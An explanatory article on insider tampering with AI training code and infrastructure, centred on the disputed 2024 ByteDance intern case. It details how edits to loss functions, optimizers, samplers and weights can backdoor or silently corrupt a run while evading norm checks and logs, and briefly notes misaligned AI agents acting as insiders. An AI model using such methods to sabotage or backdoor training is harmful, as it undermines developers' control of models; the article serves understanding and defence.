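# Insider tampering with reward code and training infrastructure, including the 2024 ByteDance case

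## Which parts of a training run can someone with access change?

Developers train large AI models on clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, using software that many of their staff can edit. Insider tampering is the deliberate use of that access to damage a model or change what it learns, and it need not involve the training data. The subject drew wide attention in 2024 through allegations that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had sabotaged model training by altering code.

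*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, including vendors and repair staff. For a training run, the relevant insiders are only the employees, interns and contractors whose legitimate access lets them change how a model learns. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, points out that such people can skip the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need. How much they can do depends on which files they can write to, which is easiest to see by following a single training step.

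### One training step

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training run is one continuous attempt to find good weights through small update steps that all follow the same routine. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes a modest run of 4,768 steps. Each step covered 32 × 16 × 1,024 = 524,288 tokens, or about 2.5 billion in the whole run.

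Each training step starts when the program loads a batch of text from data files, usually on a disk that the whole cluster shares. According to Argonne National Laboratory's course slides *pretraining llms* (2026), the same random seed, data files and mixture weights reproduce the same batches on every machine and in every run. The random seed is the starting number that makes a computer's random choices repeatable. The mixture weights set how much of each batch comes from web pages, program code and other sources. Someone who changes those weights in a configuration file changes what the model trains on without editing any documents.

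The model then predicts each next token in the batch, and a loss function measures how wrong it was. This is usually cross-entropy, which gives each token a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The loss code has no standard location. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, looked at three popular public code collections and found the loss in separate modules in two of them, and inside each model's own code in the third.

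The backward pass then computes gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Large runs divide this work among many processes, which are copies of the training program that run in parallel, usually one for each GPU. Each process sees a different part of the batch and computes different gradients. *Getting Started with Distributed Data Parallel* (Li, 2019), a tutorial for the widely used PyTorch library, explains how the copies stay identical. The library attaches a function to each block of weights that combines the gradients from all processes during the backward pass, normally by averaging them. Every copy then applies the same update, so a bad gradient value from one process affects all of them. A slow process also holds up the rest, which may time out while they wait.

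The optimizer turns the averaged gradients into changes of the weights. Most language models use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every weight: m, of its recent gradients, and v, of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first steps, the update is

θ ← θ − η · [ m / (√v + ε) + λθ ]

where θ is the weight, η the learning rate (the size of the step), λ a small pull towards zero and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the run that *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes, η peaked at 0.0006 and λ was 0.1, and the program first scaled down any gradient whose overall length exceeded 1. All of these are plain numbers that someone typed into a file. Even the choice of optimizer can be a line of text. verl's *Config Explanation*, the manual page for an open-source training library, lists one setting for the optimizer's name and another for the module from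 which the program imports it. Whoever edits those two lines can put different code in charge of every weight.

The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the optimizer's running averages. *AraSSM* (2026), which describes an Arabic language model, reports saving one every 5,000 steps and resuming automatically from the latest because the machines were not always available. Resuming is also routine on large clusters. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a month of training on 384 GPUs with occasional restarts after machines failed. By default, verl resumes from the latest checkpoint in a named folder, so a person who can write to that folder can replace the model at the next restart without changing the code or data.

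### One step of reinforcement learning

Once a model can predict text, developers usually train it further on its own answers. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which the training program draws a question Q and has the model generate several answers, a₁ to a_G. A verifier V, which is code, checks each answer against a rule, a test or a known solution. It assigns the reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Gradient steps then make the rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely.

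Many current methods compare a model's answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The model is trained only on the scores and is never shown the correct answer. A program therefore supplies the training target, which in ordinary training is the next token in the data. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report on a model trained this way, similarly compares its environments, the packages that hold the tasks and their scoring code, to the datasets used in earlier training.

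The scoring code, or reward function, can be very short. verl's *Quickstart* uses school mathematics problems. Its reward function, in a library file called gsm8k.py, finds the number after four hash signs, compares it with the known solution and returns 1 or 0. verl's *Implement Reward Function for Dataset* describes a variant that gives 0.1 for an answer in the right format with the wrong number. Changing one value is enough to switch between the two rules.

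When no rule can judge an answer, as with an essay, a separate trained model called a reward model may score it. The configuration file also contains the path to this model. Another setting can hold the path to a user's own reward function, and when it does, the code in verl's *Reward Loop* uses that function directly. Scores can also come from several functions at once, which *INTELLECT-3* combines using adjustable weights.

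The reward code may run on different machines from those that do the training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which a small group of machines updates the weights and a larger group generates the answers. Separate network services compute the rewards, including a sandbox that runs code against tests, a mathematics checker and a language model that acts as judge. verl-omni's *Using an External HTTP Scorer Service* shows how to put the network address of such a service in the command that launches training. A different team may well maintain that service, and its staff can then affect the training without access to the training code.

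A single training run can call one such function many times. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) estimates 199,662 verifier calls in one run that taught a model to write formally verified programs.

### Who can write to what

These files are stored in a few places. A code repository holds the team's own programs and their history. Libraries are code that the team installs, though a team can edit them too. Hugging Face, for example, runs its experiments on an internal copy of a public library so that staff can change it quickly. A container image packages the operating system and the libraries, so that every machine starts the program from the same copy. Shared disks hold data and checkpoints, often for several teams at once. Configuration files and launch scripts connect these parts. Permissions differ between developers, so the right-hand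 column below lists who is likely to have write access.

| Part of the run | What governs it | Where it lives | Who can usually write to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Data files, seed, mixture weights | Shared disk, configuration file | Researchers, interns, data contractors |
| Loss | Loss function | Code repository or library | Researchers, interns |
| Gradients and averaging | PyTorch and communication libraries | Container image | Infrastructure engineers, researchers who build their own images |
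| Weight update | Optimizer, learning rate, clipping limit | Library, configuration file | Researchers, interns |
| Checkpoint | Save folder, interval, resume setting | Shared disk, configuration file | Anyone whose jobs can write to the folder |
| Sampled answers | Number per question, length limit, randomness | Configuration file, answer-generating software | Researchers, infrastructure engineers |
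| Reward | Verifier, reward model, weights of the scores | Library, separate file or network service | Researchers, contractors who build tasks |
| Launch | Job script, choice of image | Repository, home folder, cluster scheduler | Whoever starts the run, infrastructure engineers |

Automated agents can also change a training run if a researcher lets them edit code or start jobs. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists bugs that such agents might insert as a threat, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) treats an AI model with authorised access as a possible insider.

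Seniority is a poor guide to what someone can change in a training run. An intern needs to edit the loss function and launch jobs to do their work, and if a shared disk has loose permissions, the intern's account may also be able to overwrite another team's checkpoints. An infrastructure engineer may never open a reward function but still maintain the software image that every run starts from.

### Stealing, breaking and steering

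*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes the risk that people with privileged access might misuse internal models, steal them or maliciously modify them. The aim of modification can be either to make training fail or to steer what the model learns.

Theft only requires the ability to read and copy information, and it leaves the model unchanged. RAND, a US research institute, calls a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they hold the results of its spending on data, computing and research in one set of files. Know-how is harder to locate because it is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on.

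Breaking or steering a training run requires write access. An insider who breaks a run wants to delay the model, make it worse, or prevent it from being finished. The nearest category in the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, is the one Vassilev's slides list as availability breakdown. An insider who steers a run wants it to succeed but to produce a model that behaves in some way its developer did not choose. This is closer to an integrity violation, an attack that causes wrong outputs.

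Steering a model looks much harder than breaking it. Almost any wrong number in a place that matters will degrade a model, but a particular new behaviour has to survive the rest of training and leave the model good enough to release. The ByteDance allegations are about breaking, and they concern ordinary training code rather than reward functions.

### Changing code and poisoning data

Most research on corrupted training has dealt with data poisoning. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) summarises the standard version, in which an attacker slips a small number of examples into the dataset. Each pairs a trigger, such as an odd word or a patch of pixels, with the output the attacker wants. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and this hidden response is called a backdoor. *Security of Language Models for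 Code* (2024) distinguishes data poisoners, who control only the data, from model poisoners, who can manipulate the training process itself.

Poisoned examples affect only the training steps that load them, whereas a changed line in the loss function or the optimizer affects every step. In the modest run above, that means all 4,768 steps and 2.5 billion tokens.

One line of code can spoil a training run, as an accidental bug at Hugging Face showed. The company's SmolLM3 model was too large for one GPU in the set-up it used, so the program split each copy between two. A line in the file trainer.py gave both halves the same random seed, so their starting weights were correlated when they should have been independent. The loss looked normal. After about a trillion tokens, tests showed that the model, with 3 billion weights, was doing worse than an older one with 1.7 billion, and the team started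 again. Searching all 24 terabytes of training data would not have found the bug, because it was in the code.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that the same kind of access can serve to steer. Their altered loss function first computes the ordinary loss ℓₘ on the real batch. It then makes altered copies of the examples, adds the trigger and the attacker's chosen label, and computes a second loss ℓₘ* on those. What it returns is a blend (the full version has an optional third term):

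ℓ = α₀ℓₘ + α₁ℓₘ*

The optimizer then minimises this number as usual, and the model learns both tasks. The attacker has seen neither the data nor the resulting model and so cannot set α₀ and α₁ by hand. Instead, the code calculates the balance during training. In one demonstration, a model built to count the faces in a photograph also learned to recognise particular people. In another, a model that classified reviews rated every review containing a certain name as positive. These models were far smaller than current language models, so it is unclear how well the method scales, but training a language model also uses a loss function.

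The line between code and data is less clear when a script prepares the data. Another Hugging Face bug, in a processing script, blanked the system message (the instructions that open a conversation) in every example of a fine-tuning set. The original datasets were intact, but the team found the blank messages in the processed examples after the model kept ignoring the personas it was given. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's method leaves no file of altered examples to inspect, because the poisoned examples exist only in memory during the step that uses them.

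## What happened at ByteDance in 2024, and what is disputed?

Tian Keyu joined ByteDance's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021 and stayed for three years, longer than any other intern in his group. The group researched models that generate images and video, and interns led several of its projects. Tian's project in 2024 had access to more than a thousand GPUs, according to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). ByteDance dismissed him that August, accusing him of sabotaging colleagues' training runs. Tian admits that he stopped another intern's jobs about five times. He denies the more serious allegations, which former colleagues set out in detail in October 2026. Those allegations concern the optimizer, the data loader, saved weights and other ordinary training files, not reward functions.

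### From a rumour to a lawsuit

The affair became public on Friday 18 October 2024, when an anonymous message spread through groups on WeChat, China's main messaging app. Its author wrote that an intern had put destructive code into the model training of a leading technology company. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) gives the figures in the message as more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars in losses. TechNode also relayed a report that soon followed from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian. According to Jiemian, in June a doctoral student, unhappy with how the team allocated resources, had exploited a weakness in Hugging Face, the site from which developers download models and code. The detailed press accounts of 2026 do not repeat the claim about Hugging Face, and mention the site only as the place where one of Tian's colleagues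 found a clean copy of a damaged file.

ByteDance responded on 19 October on Toutiao, its own content platform. It confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with the training of a research project (as quoted in English by Futurism), but denied any effect on commercial projects, online services or its large models. It also called the rumoured figures "seriously exaggerated" (in the translation printed by DIGIT) and gave no figures of its own.

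Two days after the denial, Fortune published Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024), whose full headline still gave $10 million in damage as a fact. The Chinese phrase means roughly "upwards of ten million dollars", which may be why English versions differ. The best public clue to ByteDance's own estimate is the 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, that it later claimed in court. Plaintiffs seldom have a reason to claim too little, though ByteDance may have claimed only the losses it thought it could prove.

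On 5 November, ByteDance's discipline and ethics committee sent all staff a notice with more details. 凤凰网's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix, reproduces its wording. ByteDance identified the intern only by his surname and dated his attacks to June and July 2024. The company wrote that he had resented how the team divided its resources, and had attacked the training of a research project by writing and altering code. It had ended his internship and informed his university and two anti-fraud alliances of companies. The university has not made public what it did.

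The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted ByteDance's civil suit on 25 November. The company asked for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to Wang and Jin, who cited the website of China's Supreme People's Procuratorate. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but suing an intern for such a sum is unusual. It also described the target of the tampering as the training of a large language model, which conflicts with later accounts that name image and video projects.

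Unnamed people inside ByteDance told 凤凰网 that the company sued Tian because it thought he had no sense of having done wrong. They said it had at first left the matter to the university, but Tian then repeatedly told outsiders that another intern was responsible and complained to the police about a false rumour. Tian disputes part of this account.

### The award and the open letter

Less than three weeks after the court took the case, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, gave a best paper award to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (VAR), which describes a way of generating images. Tian, whom ByteDance was suing, was its first author. SHINE's *Former ByteDance intern wins NeurIPS award amid legal battle* describes the work as a joint publication of ByteDance and Peking University. NeurIPS told critics that it judged papers on their scientific merit and did not consider who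 had written them.

An anonymous open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, urged the research community to reconsider the award. The letter conceded that the paper was technically sound but objected to Tian's conduct, and it accused him of much more than ByteDance had. It alleged that he had sabotaged at least two projects over five months, changed the PyTorch library on machines that colleagues used, damaged colleagues' saved weights, and used hacking to get GPUs for his own project.

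This letter made the five-month claim public in December 2024, long before Tian had investors, so it is unlikely that his former colleagues stretched two months into five to spoil his fundraising. The letter does not necessarily corroborate what the colleagues wrote later, because its anonymous writers may be some of the same people.

### The judgment and the appeal

The first-instance judgment is publicly known only through secondhand reports. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported on it on 8 October 2026, according to a summary in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit all his wages.

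ByteDance had sued in tort, which covers wrongful harm whether or not the parties have a contract. The court rejected that claim and the demand for an apology, according to 虎嗅网's *被字节开除员工估值2亿美元，“被投毒方陈述”流出* (2026). Another 虎嗅网 article, *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), cites Tian himself as the source for the court's rejection of the apology demand.

It is unclear how much Tian has to pay in total. The press describes the 500,000 yuan and the forfeited wages as two separate penalties, but Tian has said that 500,000 yuan is exactly what he earned in three years as an intern plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the 500,000 yuan may already include the wages. The judgment would show whether it does, but nobody has published it.

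The date of the judgment is also missing. *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (杨, 2026) places it shortly before the NeurIPS award. That can hardly be right, because the court would have had to decide the case within days of accepting it.

The finding of breach may leave the disputed facts unresolved. An internship agreement normally forbids an intern to interfere with other people's work, so the conduct Tian admits could be a breach on its own. The court need not have decided who altered the training library, or whether anything happened in March. The rejection of the tort claim does not clear him, because the judges may have accepted ByteDance's account of his conduct but found the size of the loss unproven, or they may have thought that contract law was the right basis.

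ByteDance appealed. On 16 October 2026, 凤凰网's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reported that the appeal was still pending and that no court finding on the colleagues' allegations was known. The proceedings against Tian are civil. A different man, an engineer surnamed Wang, received the criminal conviction that 新浪网's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) describes as Beijing's first for damaging AI models.

### The podcast and the colleagues' reply

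Bloomberg's October 2026 article was about Tian's new company. He had raised nearly $30 million, at a $200 million valuation, to build world models, which simulate how the physical world behaves. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and called this a "vigilante act". Reports differ even on basic facts about him. Phoenix's summary of the Bloomberg article gives his degree as a master's from Peking University, finished in 2025, while 凤凰网's *前字节实习生创办世界模型公司，估值已达2亿美元* (2026), which draws on the same article, gives it as a doctorate.

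Tian gave his fullest account on 12 October, on a Chinese podcast called *elsewhere*. He said that a new intern, whom he called A, joined the group in 2024. According to Tian, A first took up computing resources meant for others and then began to stop their programs, choosing colleagues who were unlikely to object. The group complained to its leader without result. Tian recalled that one evening, when he and a colleague were the last to leave, the colleague had submitted no jobs because A would only shut them down.

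Tian then had GPT write a program that could stall or stop A's jobs, so that A would lose the extra GPUs and other people could use them. He said he did this by hand about five times in about ten days. He called it "simple justice", but also immature and wrong. When the host asked whether his conduct was like A's, he said it was different because A had administrator rights and acted more openly. None of the reports gives A's side.

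Less than 13 hours after the podcast appeared, former members of the group published a long statement in Chinese and English on the code-sharing site GitHub. They described a campaign of sabotage lasting from March to July 2024, and included code samples and an account of how they had found it. Huxiu (虎嗅网) counted five former colleagues who vouched for the statement under their own names, including the first author of the image-generation project LlamaGen and two joint first authors of the video-generation project Goku.

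The number of witnesses differs between reports. 虎嗅网's other article of 13 October, published less than half an hour earlier, names only three. Its reporters had seen a privately circulated document, so they may have had an earlier version of it. They looked up the three on GitHub and found that all three had ByteDance internships and two were joint first authors of Goku. This makes it likely that the witnesses are who they say they are and were close enough to know what happened.

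The people who signed their names to these accusations are not neutral. They say they lost months of work, and early in their account they urge Tian's partners and investors to check his record carefully. But unlike the anonymous writers of 2024, they have something to lose if their accusations prove false.

### Three versions of the same months

Tian, ByteDance and the former colleagues agree that he interfered with training jobs in the summer of 2024 and that ByteDance dismissed him for it, but they agree on little else.

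| | Tian, October 2026 | ByteDance, October and November 2024 | Former colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About ten days, about five interventions | June to July 2024 | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Targets | The jobs of one intern, A | A research project in the commercial technology team | LlamaGen first, then mainly Goku |
| Method | A program that stalled or stopped jobs | Writing and altering code | Altered PyTorch files, damaged weights, stopped processes, a hidden way to run commands |
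| Motive | Anger at A's treatment of others | Resentment over the allocation of resources | Shortage of GPUs for his own project |
| Discovery | He lost his access quickly, then explained himself and apologised at a large meeting | No public account | An altered library file on 30 July, scripts in his directory on 31 July |

Tian's account is weakest on how long the tampering lasted, because there he contradicts his former employer as well as his former colleagues. On the podcast he denied that he had kept going for two months, then added that it did "count as continuing, I suppose", though not day and night. After an internal investigation, ByteDance told its entire staff that the tampering had lasted two months. The company is his opponent in court and has never published its records, but it had access to them and settled on June and July before it filed any suit.

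The colleagues are the only source for what happened before June. Their account includes an image of what they say is a change Tian submitted to ByteDance's internal code repository in March 2024. The change added random noise to the weights of a text model that LlamaGen depended on. They say LlamaGen would not train properly for weeks, until its first author downloaded a fresh copy of the weights from Hugging Face. Nobody looked for a culprit at the time, so ByteDance may have investigated only the later failures, which would explain why its dates begin in June. The company may also have looked at the March evidence and not been convinced. An outsider cannot tell from an image whether a code change is genuine, but ByteDance could check its repository in minutes.

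Tian says he "absolutely never touched" anyone's experiments but A's. The colleagues reply that Goku was a team project from the start, so nobody could attack it and harm only one person. The damage they describe is hard to reconcile with five interventions. They say Goku's training at first failed every day or two, and later could barely run for two or three hours. During the worst one or two months, by their account, staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle watched the runs in shifts around the clock and held handover meetings every morning and evening.

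The two versions may overlap. If A worked on Goku, some of the interruptions that the colleagues remember could be the ones Tian admits. Large training runs also often fail without sabotage, so some of the other interruptions may have had nothing to do with him. But these explanations cover only jobs that stopped. 虎嗅网 argued on 14 October that stopping or stalling one person's jobs cannot explain code that made training go wrong without visible errors, or a period of disruption that began in March. The argument is sound if the code is real and Tian put it there.

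Tian and his colleagues therefore disagree mainly about the method. Tian says his program openly ended jobs, as any administrator can. The colleagues describe files that left jobs running but corrupted their results in ways that looked like random faults. ByteDance's phrase "writing and altering code" fits the colleagues' account better, since a program that only stops jobs doesn't alter anyone's code. But it is a short phrase in a disciplinary notice, and ByteDance did not say which code it meant.

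Motive is harder to judge, and none of the three explanations fits the whole period well. Tian said that he never lacked GPUs, but the colleagues say he was very short of them. According to their statement, his image project and Goku had roughly equal shares when Goku began in April. In June a rival company, Kuaishou, released a video model, and ByteDance's managers began to give Goku priority, including first access to newly rented GPUs. Resentment over resources would therefore fit the period from June onwards.

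The protest explanation does not fit March, when LlamaGen was a small project led by an intern and used fewer than 100 GPUs. 虎嗅网's *双面田柯宇* (2026) argues from this that nobody was monopolising the cluster then, so Tian had nothing to protest. The same fact also weakens ByteDance's explanation for that early period, because taking LlamaGen's GPUs would have gained him little. The 2024 open letter offers another motive, that he wanted to eliminate competing lines of research. LlamaGen and VAR belonged to the same family of image generators, so rivalry is plausible but unconfirmed.

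### 30 and 31 July 2024

The only detailed account of the discovery comes from the colleagues, and 凤凰网's article of 16 October summarises it. On the morning of 30 July, a team member investigating yet another failure found that someone had changed the PyTorch source code inside the software container on one machine. The change was in DistributedSampler, which decides which process reads which training examples and in what order.

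The team reported the change the same day and checked who had logged in to the machine. They found only its owner and Tian. The group's leader asked Tian why he had logged in, and he replied that he had wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence, so they did not pursue the matter any further that day.

On 31 July another member of the team found scripts in Tian's personal directory. Some had names that matched parts of a training program, such as raw_adamw.py, which suggests the AdamW optimizer, and clip_grad.py, which suggests the step that limits the size of gradients. Another was called kill.py. Everyone who had been looking for the fault stopped their other work to compare the scripts with the previous months' failures, and they concluded that the scripts explained the failures. ByteDance's security staff then questioned Tian, who remained strikingly calm, according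 to his colleagues. The company dismissed him in August.

The colleagues write that Tian was in the chat group where they discussed the failures and attended the daily meetings about them. They allege that he used what he learned there to change his code and evade their search, and this part of the story particularly angered them. Tian did not say on the podcast what he had been doing during the search.

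The login record from those two days links Tian to the machine but does not show what he did there. Such a login is not unusual in itself. 虎嗅网 notes that anyone in charge of a thousand-GPU project needs login access to training machines, and that researchers routinely modify PyTorch while debugging large runs. Tian's reply to the leader could therefore have been true.

The scripts are more incriminating, because it is hard to think of an honest use for some of what the colleagues describe. But their location may not prove that Tian put them there. The colleagues say that members of the group could read and write files in each other's directories on the shared storage, to avoid keeping several copies of very large datasets. If Tian's directory was on that storage, another member could in principle have added the files. There is no sign that anyone did, and Tian has not suggested it in 2026.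 A court would probably still want to know which user account created the files and when, but the published accounts do not include that information.

According to the login record, only one person besides the owner had logged in to the altered machine, and the scripts were in that person's directory. He also admits secretly interfering with a colleague's jobs at about that time. A frame-up would require someone to plant a whole set of scripts in the directory of a person who happened to have both logged in to that machine and interfered with those jobs. Together, the login record and the scripts make the colleagues' version more likely, although it depends on records that only ByteDance and the colleagues have seen.

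### What Tian admits and what he denies

Tian says he broke the company's rules, interfered with A's experiments and wasted his colleagues' time. He says he explained everything at a large online meeting at the end of July 2024 and apologised to everyone there. If the colleagues' dates are right, the meeting must have been on 31 July, unless "the end of July" was approximate. He also says he apologised sincerely before the judge, considers the award of 500,000 yuan fair and accepts that he should pay it.

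He rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press uses for the affair, and calls talk of viruses and of attack and defence baseless. He denies that his actions affected anyone's research or papers apart from A's experiments. He also calls it a pure rumour that he won his best paper award by taking resources from others. When the host asked him at the end of the podcast to swear that he had told the truth, he wished himself a lifetime of failed research if he had lied.

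His account of how he behaved after his dismissal is open to question. On the podcast he said that he had never blamed anyone else and had "never denied" what he did. But 虎嗅网 describes a screenshot, widely circulated in October 2024, in which he appears to say that he left ByteDance after finishing his paper, and that someone else then altered the code and pinned it on him. Unnamed ByteDance employees and the open letter also accused him of shifting the blame. Screenshots are easy to fake, and the other two sources are on the opposing side, so this evidence doesn't prove that he blamed someone else. If the screenshot is genuine, his denial on the podcast is false on a point that has nothing to do with optimizers or random seeds, and his estimate of five interventions deserves less trust as well.

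He does confirm that he went to the police, but gives a different reason. He says that the company had asked him who was writing online posts about the case, and that he did not know. He hoped the police could find out, and went to them only after checking with the company.

The colleagues also allege that the model Tian provided for daily internal tests was PixArt, an openly available image generator, and not the one his project was training. 虎嗅网 found no public technical evidence for this allegation.

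Tian had not publicly answered the colleagues' technical material by 15 October 2026, according to 虎嗅网. ByteDance had not commented on the material when the first reports appeared two days earlier, and it has never said publicly whether it accepts the colleagues' starting date of March.

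## How did the alleged changes work, and why were they taken for ordinary faults?

Anyone can test part of the colleagues' technical material without ByteDance's records, because it describes small edits to widely used training code, and the effect of each edit follows from how that code works. None of the edits changes a reward function. They would do very different amounts of damage, and one would probably do little on its own.

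### Noise in the text encoder

LlamaGen, the first alleged target, made images from written captions. It used flan-t5-xxl, an openly available text encoder from Google, to turn each caption into numbers that the image model could use. 虎嗅网 reported on 13 October 2026 that the March 2024 code change mixed random noise into the encoder's weights and then scaled them back to their original overall size.

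The usual measure of the weights' overall size is their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. It is a quick check for faults, because corrupted numbers often push it far from its usual value. But very different sets of weights can have the same norm. Two weights of 3 and 4 have a norm of 5. Adding noise of 4 and −3 turns them into 7 and 1, with a norm of 7.07. Multiplying both by 5/7.07 brings the norm back to 5, but the weights are now 4.95 and 0.71.

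Cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two sets of weights and ignores their size, does show the damage:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

Here w · w′ is the sum of the products of matching weights, and ‖w‖ is the norm. The result is 1 for identical patterns and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the small example it is 0.71. An encoder of this kind has billions of weights, so random noise has almost no overlap with the original. If the noise has r times the norm of the weights, the similarity is close to 1/√(1 + r²). That is 0.71 when r is 1, 0.32 when r is 3 and 0.10 when r is 10, and the norm check passes in all three cases. The press accounts do not give r, so it is unclear how much of the original encoder remained.

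If the code is genuine, the edit that restores the norm is the hardest to explain as an accident. A failing disk or a broken download can corrupt a file of weights, but neither would restore the norm afterwards.

Reports differ on where the noise was added. 虎嗅网's article of 14 October also places it in the weights, but on 15 October 虎嗅网 placed it in the text features, the encoder's stored outputs, which the team kept on a shared disk. Replacing the weights would not fix damaged features until someone recomputed them. The colleagues say that a new download of the weights solved the problem, which supports the account that the noise was in the weights. Both accounts could be loosely true, since an encoder with noisy weights also produces bad features, and LlamaGen reportedly relied on features that Tian supplied.

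### Data shuffled by the clock

Normally, PyTorch's DistributedSampler has every process shuffle the full list of examples with the same seed. With N processes, the first takes items 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 and so on, the second takes items 2, N + 2, 2N + 2 and so on, and together all N processes cover the list once. According to a 17 October article by 虎嗅网, which compared the colleagues' code with PyTorch's documentation, each process in the altered version took its seed from the clock, in nanoseconds. Each process would then have shuffled the list differently, so their shares would have overlapped.

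How much data would this lose? Each process picks a given example with a chance of 1/N, so the chance that all N processes miss it is

(1 − 1/N)^N

In one epoch, 34% of the examples never come up with 8 processes, and 37% with 512. With 512, another 37% come up once, 18% twice and 8% more often. 虎嗅网 wrote that the training repeated some examples dozens of times. That is practically impossible within one epoch, because an example has only about a one in ten million chance of coming up even ten times. Frequent restarts would not explain the repeats either, since they reshuffle the list without adding draws. Dozens of repeats would take dozens of epochs, and a healthy run of that length repeats every example just as often.

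The 37% figure is an upper limit. The colleagues found the altered sampler on one machine, and if the other 99 in a group of 100 were still dividing the data properly, each epoch would miss only about 1% of the examples. Later epochs would pick up most of those. With a large dataset, this would hardly harm the model.

More importantly, the team would have lost the ability to repeat a failure. When the loss suddenly jumps, an engineer can reload the last checkpoint and feed the model the same batches again. If the jump returns, the data or the code is probably at fault. Otherwise, the engineer suspects the hardware. If the random seed comes from the clock, the rerun gets different batches, so a jump caused by the data or the code may not return, and the engineer then tests healthy machines.

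This edit is also the easiest to explain innocently. Programmers often take a seed from the clock when they want a different shuffle each time, and someone studying the sampler might try that. Tian said he logged in to study the sampler, but he has not said that he made this edit.

### An optimizer that steps uphill

The optimizer normally moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. PyTorch has a setting that reverses this, for tasks where a higher number is better. According to 虎嗅网, the altered file forced that setting on, regardless of what the user had chosen.

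If every process did this, the loss would climb from the start, and engineers would soon suspect the optimizer. 虎嗅网 describes a subtler version that acted only occasionally and only on certain processes. The other accounts do not mention this restriction, but it fits the reported symptoms much better.

Suppose one copy of the model adds each update while the others subtract it. After one step it is two updates away from them, and the gap keeps growing. AdamW moves a weight by up to roughly the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the gap in a weight could reach 0.2 after 1,000 steps, while the weights themselves are often closer to 0.02. The reversed copy's loss rises while the others look almost normal. Its gradients are still included in the average, but with 800 processes they contribute only about 0.1% of it unless they become very large.

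The colleagues describe a very similar case, in which 99 of 100 machines running the same program had nearly identical loss curves and one was clearly abnormal. When the engineers restarted the job to reproduce the fault, it had gone. Reversed updates would explain both observations, because a restart loads the same checkpoint into every copy of the model and so removes the difference between them. If the abnormal process saved the checkpoints, a restart would instead spread the damage to all the others.

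The explanation depends on how the team divided the work. In many large runs, each process updates only its own slice of the weights and sends the result to the others. A process moving uphill would then spoil that slice for everyone, and all 100 curves would go wrong together. If only one curve differed from the other 99, that implies each machine updated a full copy of the weights. ByteDance could test the colleagues' account by checking this in the project's settings.

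### Doubled gradients and lost clipping

Gradient clipping protects a run against rare, very large gradients. If the gradient's norm G exceeds a limit c, the program multiplies the whole gradient by c/G. Otherwise, it leaves the gradient alone. With a limit of 1, a gradient of norm 5 shrinks to norm 1. According to 虎嗅网, the altered file always multiplied the gradient by 2, so the same gradient would grow to norm 10. The loss of clipping is more serious than the doubling, though several reports mention only the doubling.

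The change did not show up in the logs, and nobody had to fake them to hide it. PyTorch's own clipping function returns the gradient norm measured before scaling, and the altered function did the same. The norm on a researcher's chart was therefore accurate, but the researcher could no longer use it to work out what the optimizer received.

Doubling by itself does little under AdamW, because the update divides m by √v. If every gradient doubles, m doubles and v, which averages the squares, quadruples, so that

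2m / (2√v + ε) ≈ m / √v

and the model takes practically the same step as before. 虎嗅网 compares the edit to pressing an accelerator harder while the brakes fail. The accelerator half of the comparison suits simpler optimizers, in which twice the gradient means twice the step. AdamW would overshoot only when the doubling began, because v adjusts more slowly than m, and the effect would fade over a few thousand steps.

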